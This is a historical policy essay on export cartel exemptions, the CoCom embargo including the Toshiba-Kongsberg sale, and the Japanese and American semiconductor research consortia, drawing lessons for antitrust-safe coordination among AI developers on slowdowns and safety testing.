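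Two statistical studies from the 1970s produced what Whitney calls mixed results on this question. Larson (1970) examined 47 associations and classified six as active. Associations were more likely to be active when a few firms dominated the industry and when their products were similar. Economists expect cartels to work best under those conditions, and Whitney adds that case studies also show a handful of associations behaving as cartel theory predicts. But firms with similar products can also share a warehouse or a sales agent more easily, so the link with similar products fits either account. The link with concentration is more suggestive of cartels, since small firms in crowded industries should have the most to gain from sharing costs. Both links, however, rest on only six active associations.

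Amacher, Sweeney and Tollison (1978) studied consequences instead of causes and concluded, in a passage that Goldsweig and colleagues quote, that the law "does not appear to make any difference". This weakens the case of both the law's supporters and its critics, because it suggests that the associations did not noticeably promote exports and that most of them were not powerful cartels.

The FTC's 1977 survey gives a similar impression. Only twelve associations fixed prices or divided up markets, although many others had rules that allowed it. Most American exporters faced foreign competitors, and a group that raised its price would have lost customers unless it controlled much of the world's supply. *Is Somebody "Crying Wolf"?* (Ongman, 1979) reports that Thomas Kauper, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division in the early 1970s, doubted that raising prices and restricting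 output would increase exports at all. A task force on competition had already called for repeal in 1969, partly because it feared that cooperation abroad would spill over into the domestic market.

Users of the exemption disagree. The Joint Export Trade Alliance's *Immunities and Exemptions* (2005), a submission to a federal commission reviewing antitrust law, credits joint exporting with roughly $20 billion a year in added trade. The savings it describes are plausible, since members can, for example, get volume discounts on long-term shipping contracts and share the cost of market research. The $20 billion is much harder to accept as a measure of what the law adds, because some of those exporters would have sold abroad anyway. The alliance also denied that the exemption had any costs, but it counted only costs to American consumers or commerce, which excludes higher prices paid by foreign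 buyers.

On this evidence, most associations were modest service organizations, and a few, mainly in concentrated industries with uniform products, were real export cartels. Neither kind helped American exports much overall.

### The Export Trading Company Act of 1982

Trade deficits revived the argument in the 1970s. According to Ongman, President Carter promised to curb applications of the Sherman Act that needlessly discouraged exports, but his Justice Department reaffirmed that it would enforce the Act abroad. *Economic Impact of the U.S. Export Trading Company Act* recounts that Congress was also worried about Japanese firms, whose government encouraged them to cooperate. In 1982 Congress passed a second export law, meant to give American firms large trading companies of their own and more legal certainty.

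Garvey (1983), in *Exports, Banking and Antitrust*, doubted that the United States lacked trading companies. About 2,000 already served American exporters, including subsidiaries of Japanese companies. In 1980, Mitsui's American subsidiary exported $3.8 billion of goods from the United States, and Mitsubishi's exported $3 billion.

The new law covers services as well as goods, and it replaces the FTC's after-the-fact recommendations with an advance certificate. The four standards for a certificate resemble the limits in the 1918 Act. The statute, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1982), also makes the procedure more public. The Secretary of Commerce must announce each application in the Federal Register within ten days, naming the applicants and describing what they plan to do. Certificate holders report every year. If their conduct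 stops meeting the standards, the Secretary must revoke or narrow the certificate.

Private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, and they must pay the defendant's legal costs if the court finds that the conduct met the standards. Applicants risk less, because nobody can use a refusal by the Secretary as evidence against them in an antitrust case.

Another part of the same law made the certificate less necessary by exempting export conduct from the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce, on imports or on the business of an American exporter. Firms don't have to register or apply for this exemption. An exporter whose agreement affects only foreigners is therefore probably outside the Sherman Act, and the certificate mostly adds reassurance. Garvey cites a former Commerce official who suspected that some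 early applicants did not need protection and wanted government approval as publicity.

By the 1990s Whitney expected the new certificates to overtake the old associations, even though the certificates had started slowly. The associations did decline, as he expected. Loyola University Chicago's *Jurisdiction over Export Conduct*, a chapter of an online casebook, counts only seven in May 2005. The Federal Trade Commission's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* show that three film industry bodies revoked their registrations and two fertilizer associations dissolved in the autumn of 2004 alone. But the certificates never became popular either. Just over 100 firms and groups held one in 2005, and about 80 certificates were active in 2017.

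These numbers understate how many firms take part, because one certificate can cover many companies. In July 2025, Northwest Fruit Exporters applied to amend a certificate that would then cover 71 named members, according to PolicyRisk's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales*. One change would let a Washington State apple grower also export sweet cherries under the certificate.

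The economic study of the 1982 Act describes it as the largest surviving program for certifying joint exports and notes that many other countries dropped their own exemptions in the preceding decade. The exporters' alliance, however, claimed in 2005 that most foreign governments followed the same policy as the United States. Both statements can be true, because a country that repeals its exemption may still leave its exporters alone if its competition law covers only domestic harm.

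### Who pays for the restraint

Both export laws depend on the cost falling mainly on foreigners, which gave the courts a fairly clear limit on the antitrust exemption. The phosphate exporters fell outside that limit because American taxpayers were paying for their sales.

An agreement among AI developers to sell abroad together could fit this pattern. The 1918 Act probably would not cover access to a model over the internet, because that is a service, but the 1982 Act covers "data-based services". The consortia that the American government has recently encouraged to sell AI abroad could therefore apply for a certificate if they kept their cooperation out of the domestic market.

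A coordinated slowdown would affect the domestic market, because if developers agreed to delay a more capable model, American customers would have to wait for it too. Developers could limit the delay to foreign customers, but this would do nothing about dangers that arise while they train the model or use it at home. Members of an export association keep the profits from their restraint, whereas much of the benefit of avoiding a serious accident would go to people who had never bought anything from the developers.

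Drafters of an AI safe harbor could still borrow the 1982 Act's procedures, including advance review, public notice, annual reports, limited damages and the power to revoke certificates, but they would need a different test. An official reviewing an export certificate must decide whether the agreement will substantially reduce competition at home, and an agreement to seriously slow AI development very likely would. Congress would have to let the official approve it anyway if the reduction in danger outweighed the loss to American buyers, a comparison that neither export law requires.

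## CoCom and the embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

During the Cold War, governments in more than a dozen countries asked their firms to give up profitable sales to the Soviet bloc, to keep advanced technology from its armed forces. Export associations, by contrast, had let American firms keep the profit from limiting their sales abroad. The governments coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which worked from Paris without a treaty or any power to punish its members. The embargo probably slowed the Soviet military somewhat, but Soviet agents stole or bought much of what CoCom tried to withhold, and the members quarreled over the rules for most of CoCom's existence.

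### How the committee worked

The United States and its allies worked out CoCom's framework in secret and finished it in November 1949. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubts in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that anyone ever wrote the agreement down. CoCom opened in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

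At first, American aid held CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost forty years after that, so its members must have seen some value in it apart from the aid.

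CoCom's members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these goods without special permission. They could sell some others in limited quantities, and a third group in any quantity as long as the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 in 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

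CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government for an exception, and the government took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block it. From 1974 to 1977, members refused only 101 of the 5,322 requests they considered. In 1977, the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed. The refusal rate slightly understates how strict CoCom was, because applicants withdrew another 132 requests and governments had little reason to submit hopeless ones.

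The United States argued for the strictest embargo but also submitted more than 40 percent of the requests for exceptions, largely because American firms made many of the computers that Soviet bloc buyers wanted. Some exceptions were harmful. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom's members agreed to stop proposing exceptions for it.

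Each government enforced the rules through its own laws and customs officers. Members could ask a buyer's government to certify that goods had arrived and would not go elsewhere without approval, but only the United States required foreign firms to get a new license before reselling American goods. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that CoCom had only about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Norway had six export licensing officials, while the American licensing office had 488.

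A member could also declare that its national interest required a sale and go ahead over the others' objections. An American official counted only about 12 such cases in thirty years. Governments more often avoided a refusal by not submitting awkward sales to CoCom.

### What firms did

Firms had no vote in CoCom, but governments depended on their expertise. American officials reviewing the lists consulted committees of industry and government experts. The officials needed to know, for example, who else could make an item and whether a buyer could copy it by taking it apart, and the people who knew this best often worked for companies that wanted to sell the item.

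Companies used their influence mainly to argue for shorter embargo lists. American executives complained that their allies interpreted the rules more loosely, so the Soviet bloc got the technology anyway and the American firm lost the sale. They had some evidence. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, and a French company won the contract. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* cites an estimate by a consultant to the National Academies that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

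The same rivalry gave firms a reason to watch one another. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that their companies unofficially watched for foreign competitors that evaded the rules. French officials thought commercial rivalry deterred the sale of the most advanced technology better than CoCom did, since no company wanted to create a Soviet competitor. But rivalry also made members distrust the review of exceptions. French officials suspected countries of blocking a rival's sale until they could make the product themselves, and some critics thought the meetings let members spy on one another's markets.

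A case from 1976 shows how a firm could lose business by obeying the system. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government first refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. Wrubel reports that the French had sold theirs without asking CoCom and never admitted it. CoCom therefore rejected the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

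### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known evasion began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organization linked to the KGB asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, for machines that could cut large ship propellers precisely enough to make them quiet. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

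In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes machines two storeys high that could shape propellers 30 feet across. They could move along nine axes at once, and CoCom banned the sale of machines with more than two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computer controls and software. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export.

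Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad. The ministry's inspectors did not question the application, although the model did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controls were for less advanced machines. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the companies downgraded the machines before shipping them, and that Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine then sold the Soviets four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million without Kongsberg, and labeled them as drilling machines.

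Officials disagreed about how the scheme was discovered. In the Japanese account, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. Nobody did, and he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they uncovered it from a series of clues. In both accounts, no routine check by CoCom or a licensing office caught the sale. The American press broke the story in the spring of 1987.

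The criminal penalties in Japan were light. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, prosecutors could charge them only over later shipments of parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed.

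Other penalties did much more damage. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, a ban that King's College London estimates cost over $100 million in lost exports. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did the chairman and president of its parent company, which denied knowing about the sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

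Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban imports of all Toshiba goods for up to five years, a serious threat to a company that sold $2.3 billion of electronics a year in the United States. The final law was milder. According to Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, it banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg and barred both firms and Toshiba Corporation from US government business, all for three years. The penalties in the case came from the firms' own governments and the United States, not from CoCom.

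### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

A Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviets seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. Other estimates of the damage run from $1 billion to $100 billion, so it seems nobody had a reliable figure.

The Soviets also had help from John Walker, an American Navy officer who sold them naval secrets for nearly two decades. Wrubel reports that they sought better machine tools after learning from Walker's spy ring how easily the Americans could track their submarines by propeller noise. The National Interest's *Victor III* links his spying to improvements in the Soviet navy, including a new class of submarine. One of these submarines was at sea by November 1983, when it got caught in an American frigate's sonar equipment off South Carolina.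 The Soviets had installed only two of the Toshiba machines by the end of that year, so the machines cannot explain that submarine's improvements.

Toshiba also argued that it was not the first to supply the Soviets with such equipment. A law firm it hired reported that Toshiba workers installing the machines in 1983 had seen propeller-milling equipment from a French company, Forest Line. An American government source replied, in the *Los Angeles Times*'s *Toshiba*, that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". By the time of the trial, though, American officials had made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. They had also first thought that the Soviets used the nine-axis machines for submarines, but later decided that the Soviets used the five-axis machines for submarines and the larger ones for aircraft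 carriers.

The machines very likely helped make Soviet submarines quieter, since the Soviets went to great trouble to get them and used them in a naval shipyard. But Soviet submarines were already getting quieter, and Toshiba's critics had little basis for attributing most of the improvement to one sale.

### How much the embargo slowed the Soviet military

Soviet agencies ran a large operation to get around the embargo. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, some 60 of them from the consulate near Silicon Valley. They bribed customs officers, placed agents in Western firms and set up dummy companies. A Soviet defector's documents, known as the Farewell papers, gave Western governments a list of the technology the Soviets wanted. The Defense Department used these papers to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from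 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Such figures are some evidence that the Soviets could not simply buy what they wanted and had to use slower and riskier methods, though people often cite them as proof that the embargo failed. Measuring the embargo's effect would require knowing how much the Soviets would have acquired without it, which the figure does not show.

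Estimates of the delay are rough. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. His department later gave a figure of 10–12 years for the mid-1970s, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate. The department also had an interest in showing that controls mattered. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

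European and Japanese officials were more skeptical. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked whether things would be different without CoCom, they generally answered "yes, but not much". Their governments would have restricted weapons anyway, and the Soviet Union had few exports with which to pay for Western technology. These officials wanted to sell more to the East, so they had reason to play down the embargo's value.

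The Soviet economy also made poor use of the technology it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet and gained little by risking production on an unfamiliar process. Lind and Mastanduno describe Soviet chemical plant managers who made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and the number of turns. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all try to get the same IBM computer. An embargo probably does more damage to a country that wastes much of what gets through, but the waste also makes it hard to tell how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused.

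### Better conditions than today's, and still strained

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom worked under much better conditions than the controls the United States has placed on AI chips for China since 2022, and still had serious problems. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances directed against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reinforced their sense of a common threat. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about 10 percent of their total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom also met regularly, and its decisions applied to all members at once. Today the United States negotiates with each ally separately, which has given Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment before the allies' restrictions begin.

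Wallerstein and Snyder argue that despite these advantages, CoCom's controls kept expanding, leaked badly and divided the allies. The worst division came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States banned sales of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe, and applied the ban to foreign companies that used American parts. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to fulfill their contracts, and Britain and France passed laws to stop companies from obeying the American ban. Wallerstein and Snyder think the episode left the main allies suspicious of American motives for years.

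The evidence for leaks and quarrels is strong, but the claim that controls kept expanding fits only part of CoCom's history. According to a count published by the Office of Technology Assessment, the embargo list shrank by more than half between 1952 and 1958, then changed fairly little until 1976. A count of items is a crude measure, since one new entry could cover a whole class of computers. Still, controls seem to have expanded in crises, after which allies and businesses pressed to cut them back. The pipeline ban was an American policy that went beyond what CoCom had agreed, so it is better evidence about the danger of one member acting alone than about the common list.

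Marks, by contrast, thinks export controls played a critical role in winning the Cold War, perhaps even the key role alongside the NATO alliance. His main evidence is that Russia after 1989 looked more like America in the early 1950s than like the modern West. But central planning and Stalin's decision to keep the Soviet bloc out of Western trade could have produced the same result, and Marks says this isolation made the embargo easier to enforce. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although they describe large-scale smuggling and weak enforcement.

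These writers disagree less about the facts than about what counts as success. CoCom failed to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, as Lind and Mastanduno say, but it probably kept some Soviet weapons a few years behind and made them more expensive. The writers disagree more sharply about what to do next. Marks wants a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno advise against one because a formal body would force countries that depend on trade with China to choose sides, and some might refuse to join.

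### Why CoCom ended, and what replaced it

CoCom lost its purpose as the Soviet bloc collapsed. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and German unification the next year made the old rules unworkable, because keeping controls on the former East Germany would have required a customs border inside the unified country. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. CoCom closed on March 31, 1994, and its members kept the existing list of controlled goods while they negotiated a successor.

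That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 countries, including Russia, and now has 42. Its members share a list of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow. Unlike CoCom members, they cannot veto one another's exports. The arrangement also has no official target countries. Most members had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind, but they never agreed to treat Russia or China as adversaries.

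Russia's membership weakened Wassenaar further once its relations with the West collapsed. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used information exchanges to gather intelligence. China, the main target of current American controls, is not a member. The United States has therefore mostly worked around Wassenaar, through its own rules and deals with small groups of allies.

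### What a safety agreement could borrow

A shared list with technical thresholds would carry over to AI fairly easily. AI developers or their governments could agree which abilities or amounts of computing power require testing before a company trains or releases a model. They would have to update the list often, because AI has changed much faster than Cold War machine tools did. CoCom reviewed its own lists every few years until 1985, when it switched to continuous review.

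CoCom's handling of exceptions is also worth copying, with changes. A restriction stayed in place until every member agreed to waive it, so a country that wanted to sell had to justify the sale. AI developers could likewise have to justify skipping a required test. But CoCom let commercial rivals judge one another's requests, and the suspicion this caused would probably be worse among a handful of companies selling similar products. Independent reviewers with a firm deadline would avoid much of that suspicion. They would still need to refuse some requests, or the required tests would gradually become optional.

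CoCom's legal form would also help. Governments made the agreement and each ordered its own firms to comply, so the firms avoided the antitrust danger of making promises to one another. CoCom's secrecy spared governments an awkward debate at home, but it would be a poor model for AI companies because outsiders could hardly tell a secret pact among them from a cartel.

The greatest difference is that CoCom never needed the Soviet Union's consent. Members of a coordinated slowdown would need their strongest rivals to join and would need a way to check on them. As the Cold War was ending, the National Academies faced a smaller version of this problem in advising the American government. In *Finding Common Ground* (1991), they discussed selling more goods to the East on condition that buyers used them as promised. They considered nuclear inspections and a treaty limiting conventional forces in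 Europe as models for checking this, and they expected growing Soviet openness to help. Such checks depend on the inspected country's cooperation, which CoCom had not needed for forty years.

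## Joint research against a foreign rival: Japan's VLSI project and SEMATECH, 1976–1996

Japan and the United States later paid competing chipmakers to develop technology together so that they could overtake a foreign rival, whereas CoCom's members tried to keep technology from one. In 1976 five Japanese computer companies began a four-year project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting far more circuits on a chip. In 1984 the United States passed a law to protect joint research, and in 1987 its chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium that got half its funding from the Defense Department. In both countries, firms shared research on manufacturing equipment and materials much more readily than research on their own products.

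### Japan's rise in memory chips

The contest centered on DRAMs, the memory chips that computers use to store data temporarily. One company's DRAMs were almost perfectly interchangeable with another's, and a new generation arrived about every three years (Irwin, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, 1996). The 16K chip, which held about 16,000 bits, came out in 1976, the 64K chip in 1979 and the 256K chip in 1982. Once a new generation cost no more per bit than the old one, buyers switched, and a company that was late could lose its sales within months.

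Japanese companies overtook American ones within a few years. The figures below come from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* and from METI, Japan's current trade ministry.

| Year | Japan's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 28 percent of the world chip market | METI |
| 1980 | About 25 percent; the United States has more than half | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
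| 1981 | Passes the United States in 64K DRAMs | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| 1986 | Largest chip supplier in the world | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| 1987 | 80 percent of all DRAMs | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| 1988 | 52 percent of the world chip market | METI |
| 1993 | The United States leads again | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |

The two sources probably define the market differently, so the apparent dip between 1975 and 1980 means little.

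### A joint laboratory for five rivals

The VLSI project began as a response to IBM, which Japanese companies expected to bring out a new line of computers by 1980. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara 1983), a study based on interviews and the project's internal records, traces the idea to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The companies feared losing their independence, and even the trade ministry was skeptical. In 1971 the ministry had pushed six computer makers into three pairs, but the partners had barely cooperated. The companies accepted a joint laboratory in 1976 because they could not get the subsidy without it.

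The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. They spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, including 30 billion yen in interest-free government loans. METI puts the total at 73 billion yen and the government's share at 29 billion.

About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies, worked in the joint laboratory on what the project called "common and basic" technology. Three of its six teams developed ways to draw finer circuits on silicon, and a fourth studied the silicon crystals themselves. The companies did the "applied" work in two separate groups, with Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi in one and NEC and Toshiba in the other. These group laboratories were scattered among the companies, and little information passed between them. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory, later credited its success partly to choosing "fundamental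 and common problems". The joint laboratory left out design techniques that were close to products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

Even this limited cooperation was hard to arrange. The companies argued for about half a year over where to put the laboratory and for about a year over what it should study. Masato Nebashi, the retired ministry official who managed the project, recalled that they "made no attempt to disguise their hostility".

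Tarui chose the researchers himself, mainly by academic record, and then asked the companies to lend them, which made it harder for a company to hold back its best people. Each team included people from several companies, and every Saturday all the research rooms were open to everyone. Nebashi drank with the researchers so often that one participant called his method "management by whisky". He left performance reviews to the researchers' own companies because he thought researchers who felt cut off from their employers would cooperate less.

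The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Researchers from different companies worked together on 16 percent of the inventions. Tarui considered this a sign of real interaction, but most inventions still came from people at a single company. The project did more for Japan's equipment industry. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80 percent in the project's first years to about 50 percent in 1980.

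METI credits the project with Japan's rising share of the chip market, though METI's predecessor sponsored the work. The link is plausible because, as Fujimura (2009) points out in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, DRAM productivity depended heavily on how finely a company's equipment could draw circuits, which was the project's main subject. But the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts more weight on heavy investment, reliable quality and strong domestic demand for products such as video recorders. The project probably helped Japanese companies catch up in manufacturing technology, but it does not explain why they built so many factories or ran them so well.

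### An American law for joint research

American chipmakers formed a trade association in 1977. Irwin thinks the arrival of Japanese competitors was perhaps the strongest reason, because it gave companies of very different sizes a common threat. Their shared goals included looser antitrust rules for joint research.

Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the antitrust agencies are also exempt from triple damages. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993. AI developers can use the same law for joint safety research.

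Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the 1984 Act a partial antitrust exemption. The Act does not cover agreements among companies to limit their own activities, but SEMATECH did not need such an agreement. The consortium could not sell chips and did not design them, and its members were free to do any research they liked on their own.

### SEMATECH turns to equipment suppliers

In 1987 a Defense Department advisory board warned that the decline of American chipmakers could threaten national security. Congress let the department give the research consortium SEMATECH up to $100 million a year, about half of SEMATECH's budget. By 1988 the consortium had 14 members, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments.

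*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the terms of SEMATECH membership. Each company paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2 percent, while one with $3 billion paid half a percent. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each, to work in Austin, Texas. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for that long.

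Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company with operations in the United States. Irwin and Klenow say the applicant was Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang say it was NEC.

SEMATECH first tried to improve the chipmaking process. It bought equipment, experimented with it and passed the results to members, aiming to shrink circuit lines from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. Around 1990 it shifted to paying American equipment makers to build better machines. Its spending on these projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget.

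Some members had joined for the original program. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH now gave cash to equipment companies instead of developing advanced processes.

The change still made sense for many members. They competed on production methods, but all could use better machines from the same suppliers. Keeping those machines from nonmembers was harder. At first, a supplier that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to nonmembers for a year. Suppliers and nonmembers protested strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

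### Did joint research replace the members' own?

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. One is that companies normally spend too little on research that also benefits their rivals, and a consortium commits them to spend more. The other is that a consortium lets companies spend less by saving them from repeating one another's work.

The two economists compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members. They controlled for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes from year to year, each company's age and its spending the year before. They found that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. At 1991 sales, that was about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. Members also paid about $100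 million in dues, so these figures imply that $200 million of joint research replaced roughly $400 million of work in the members' own laboratories.

Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH's members were getting the same knowledge more cheaply. They did not think this justified a subsidy, since companies already have good reason to save money.

Flamm and Wang reworked the data and found serious errors. The published paper had swapped two sets of results, and an effect it reported as a drop of about 1 percentage point was really about a hundredth of a point. When they gave larger companies more weight, the drop was still about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data, but the estimates remained unstable.

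They also disputed the reasoning. Suppose two companies must complete the same three preliminary projects before either can start on its own product, and neither can afford all three alone. If they split the projects, both can go ahead, and total research rises even though they have stopped duplicating each other's work.

Flamm and Wang still thought, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That is a reasonable reading of weak data, but the $300 million figure is much too precise. Consortia also don't seem to reduce research spending as a general rule. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that often took part in Japan's government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it.

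### Which Japanese consortia worked best

In a later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, the same two economists, Branstetter and Sakakibara, studied government-sponsored projects that began between 1980 and 1992, after the VLSI project had ended. They counted patents in each consortium's target technologies before, during and after the project, and compared participants with similar companies that had not joined. Patenting rose in both groups, which suggests that the government often chose fields that were already growing. Participants at first appeared to gain much more, but their advantage shrank to about 5 percent, measured in American patents, in a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies.

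Consortia did better when their members already worked on similar technologies and when the research was basic. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, although this effect disappeared in some tests. Budget size made surprisingly little difference. This may mean the choice of members and topics matters more than money, but the data on how much each company actually spent were poor.

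### Did SEMATECH save the American industry?

The United States regained the lead in chips in 1993, six years after SEMATECH began. One member told Irwin and Klenow that the consortium was "a key ingredient" in the recovery. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. Executives also said they had begun buying more American equipment.

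But other changes could explain most of the recovery. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a 1986 trade agreement had limited Japanese competition. Demand was also moving from memory chips toward microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had started too recently for its research to have reached many factories.

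SEMATECH's relatively small budget is another reason for doubt. It spent about $200 million a year, while the member companies in Irwin and Klenow's sample alone spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991. Irwin and Klenow found higher profits among members but could not tell whether membership had made them more productive.

A 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan, described by Flamm and Wang, measured how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly for companies that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but only a little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. If investors were right, much of the benefit went to chip users rather than to the chip sellers that the program was supposed to rescue.

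The best evidence in SEMATECH's favor is that its members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. They clearly thought membership was worth the dues, though this doesn't show that SEMATECH saved the industry. It probably helped American companies make chips more efficiently, but there is little reason to think they would have failed without it.

### Why firms guarded research close to their products

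A company gains little from a discovery that its direct competitors get at the same time. If five chipmakers all learn to make the same chip for 10 percent less, competition will push down the price, and customers will get most of the benefit. The companies therefore have less reason to pay for the research or to send good people to do it. They lose less by sharing work on basic science or on machines they all buy from the same suppliers.

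Companies held back even after joining a consortium. Many Japanese consortia owned the patents from their joint research. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that participants' patenting leveled off toward the end of projects and rose again afterward, and they suspect that companies were waiting until they could keep the patents. In interviews, companies also said that they often ran their own parallel research when a shared technology looked profitable.

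In the 1990s and 2000s, Japan tried to repeat the VLSI project's success, with disappointing results. Fujimura describes two consortia, MIRAI and Selete, that worked in the same building and studied the same kind of insulating material for transistors. But their researchers learned of each other's results only at public seminars and professional meetings. A Selete engineer admitted that the leading companies had better processes of their own and would use Selete's only if theirs failed.

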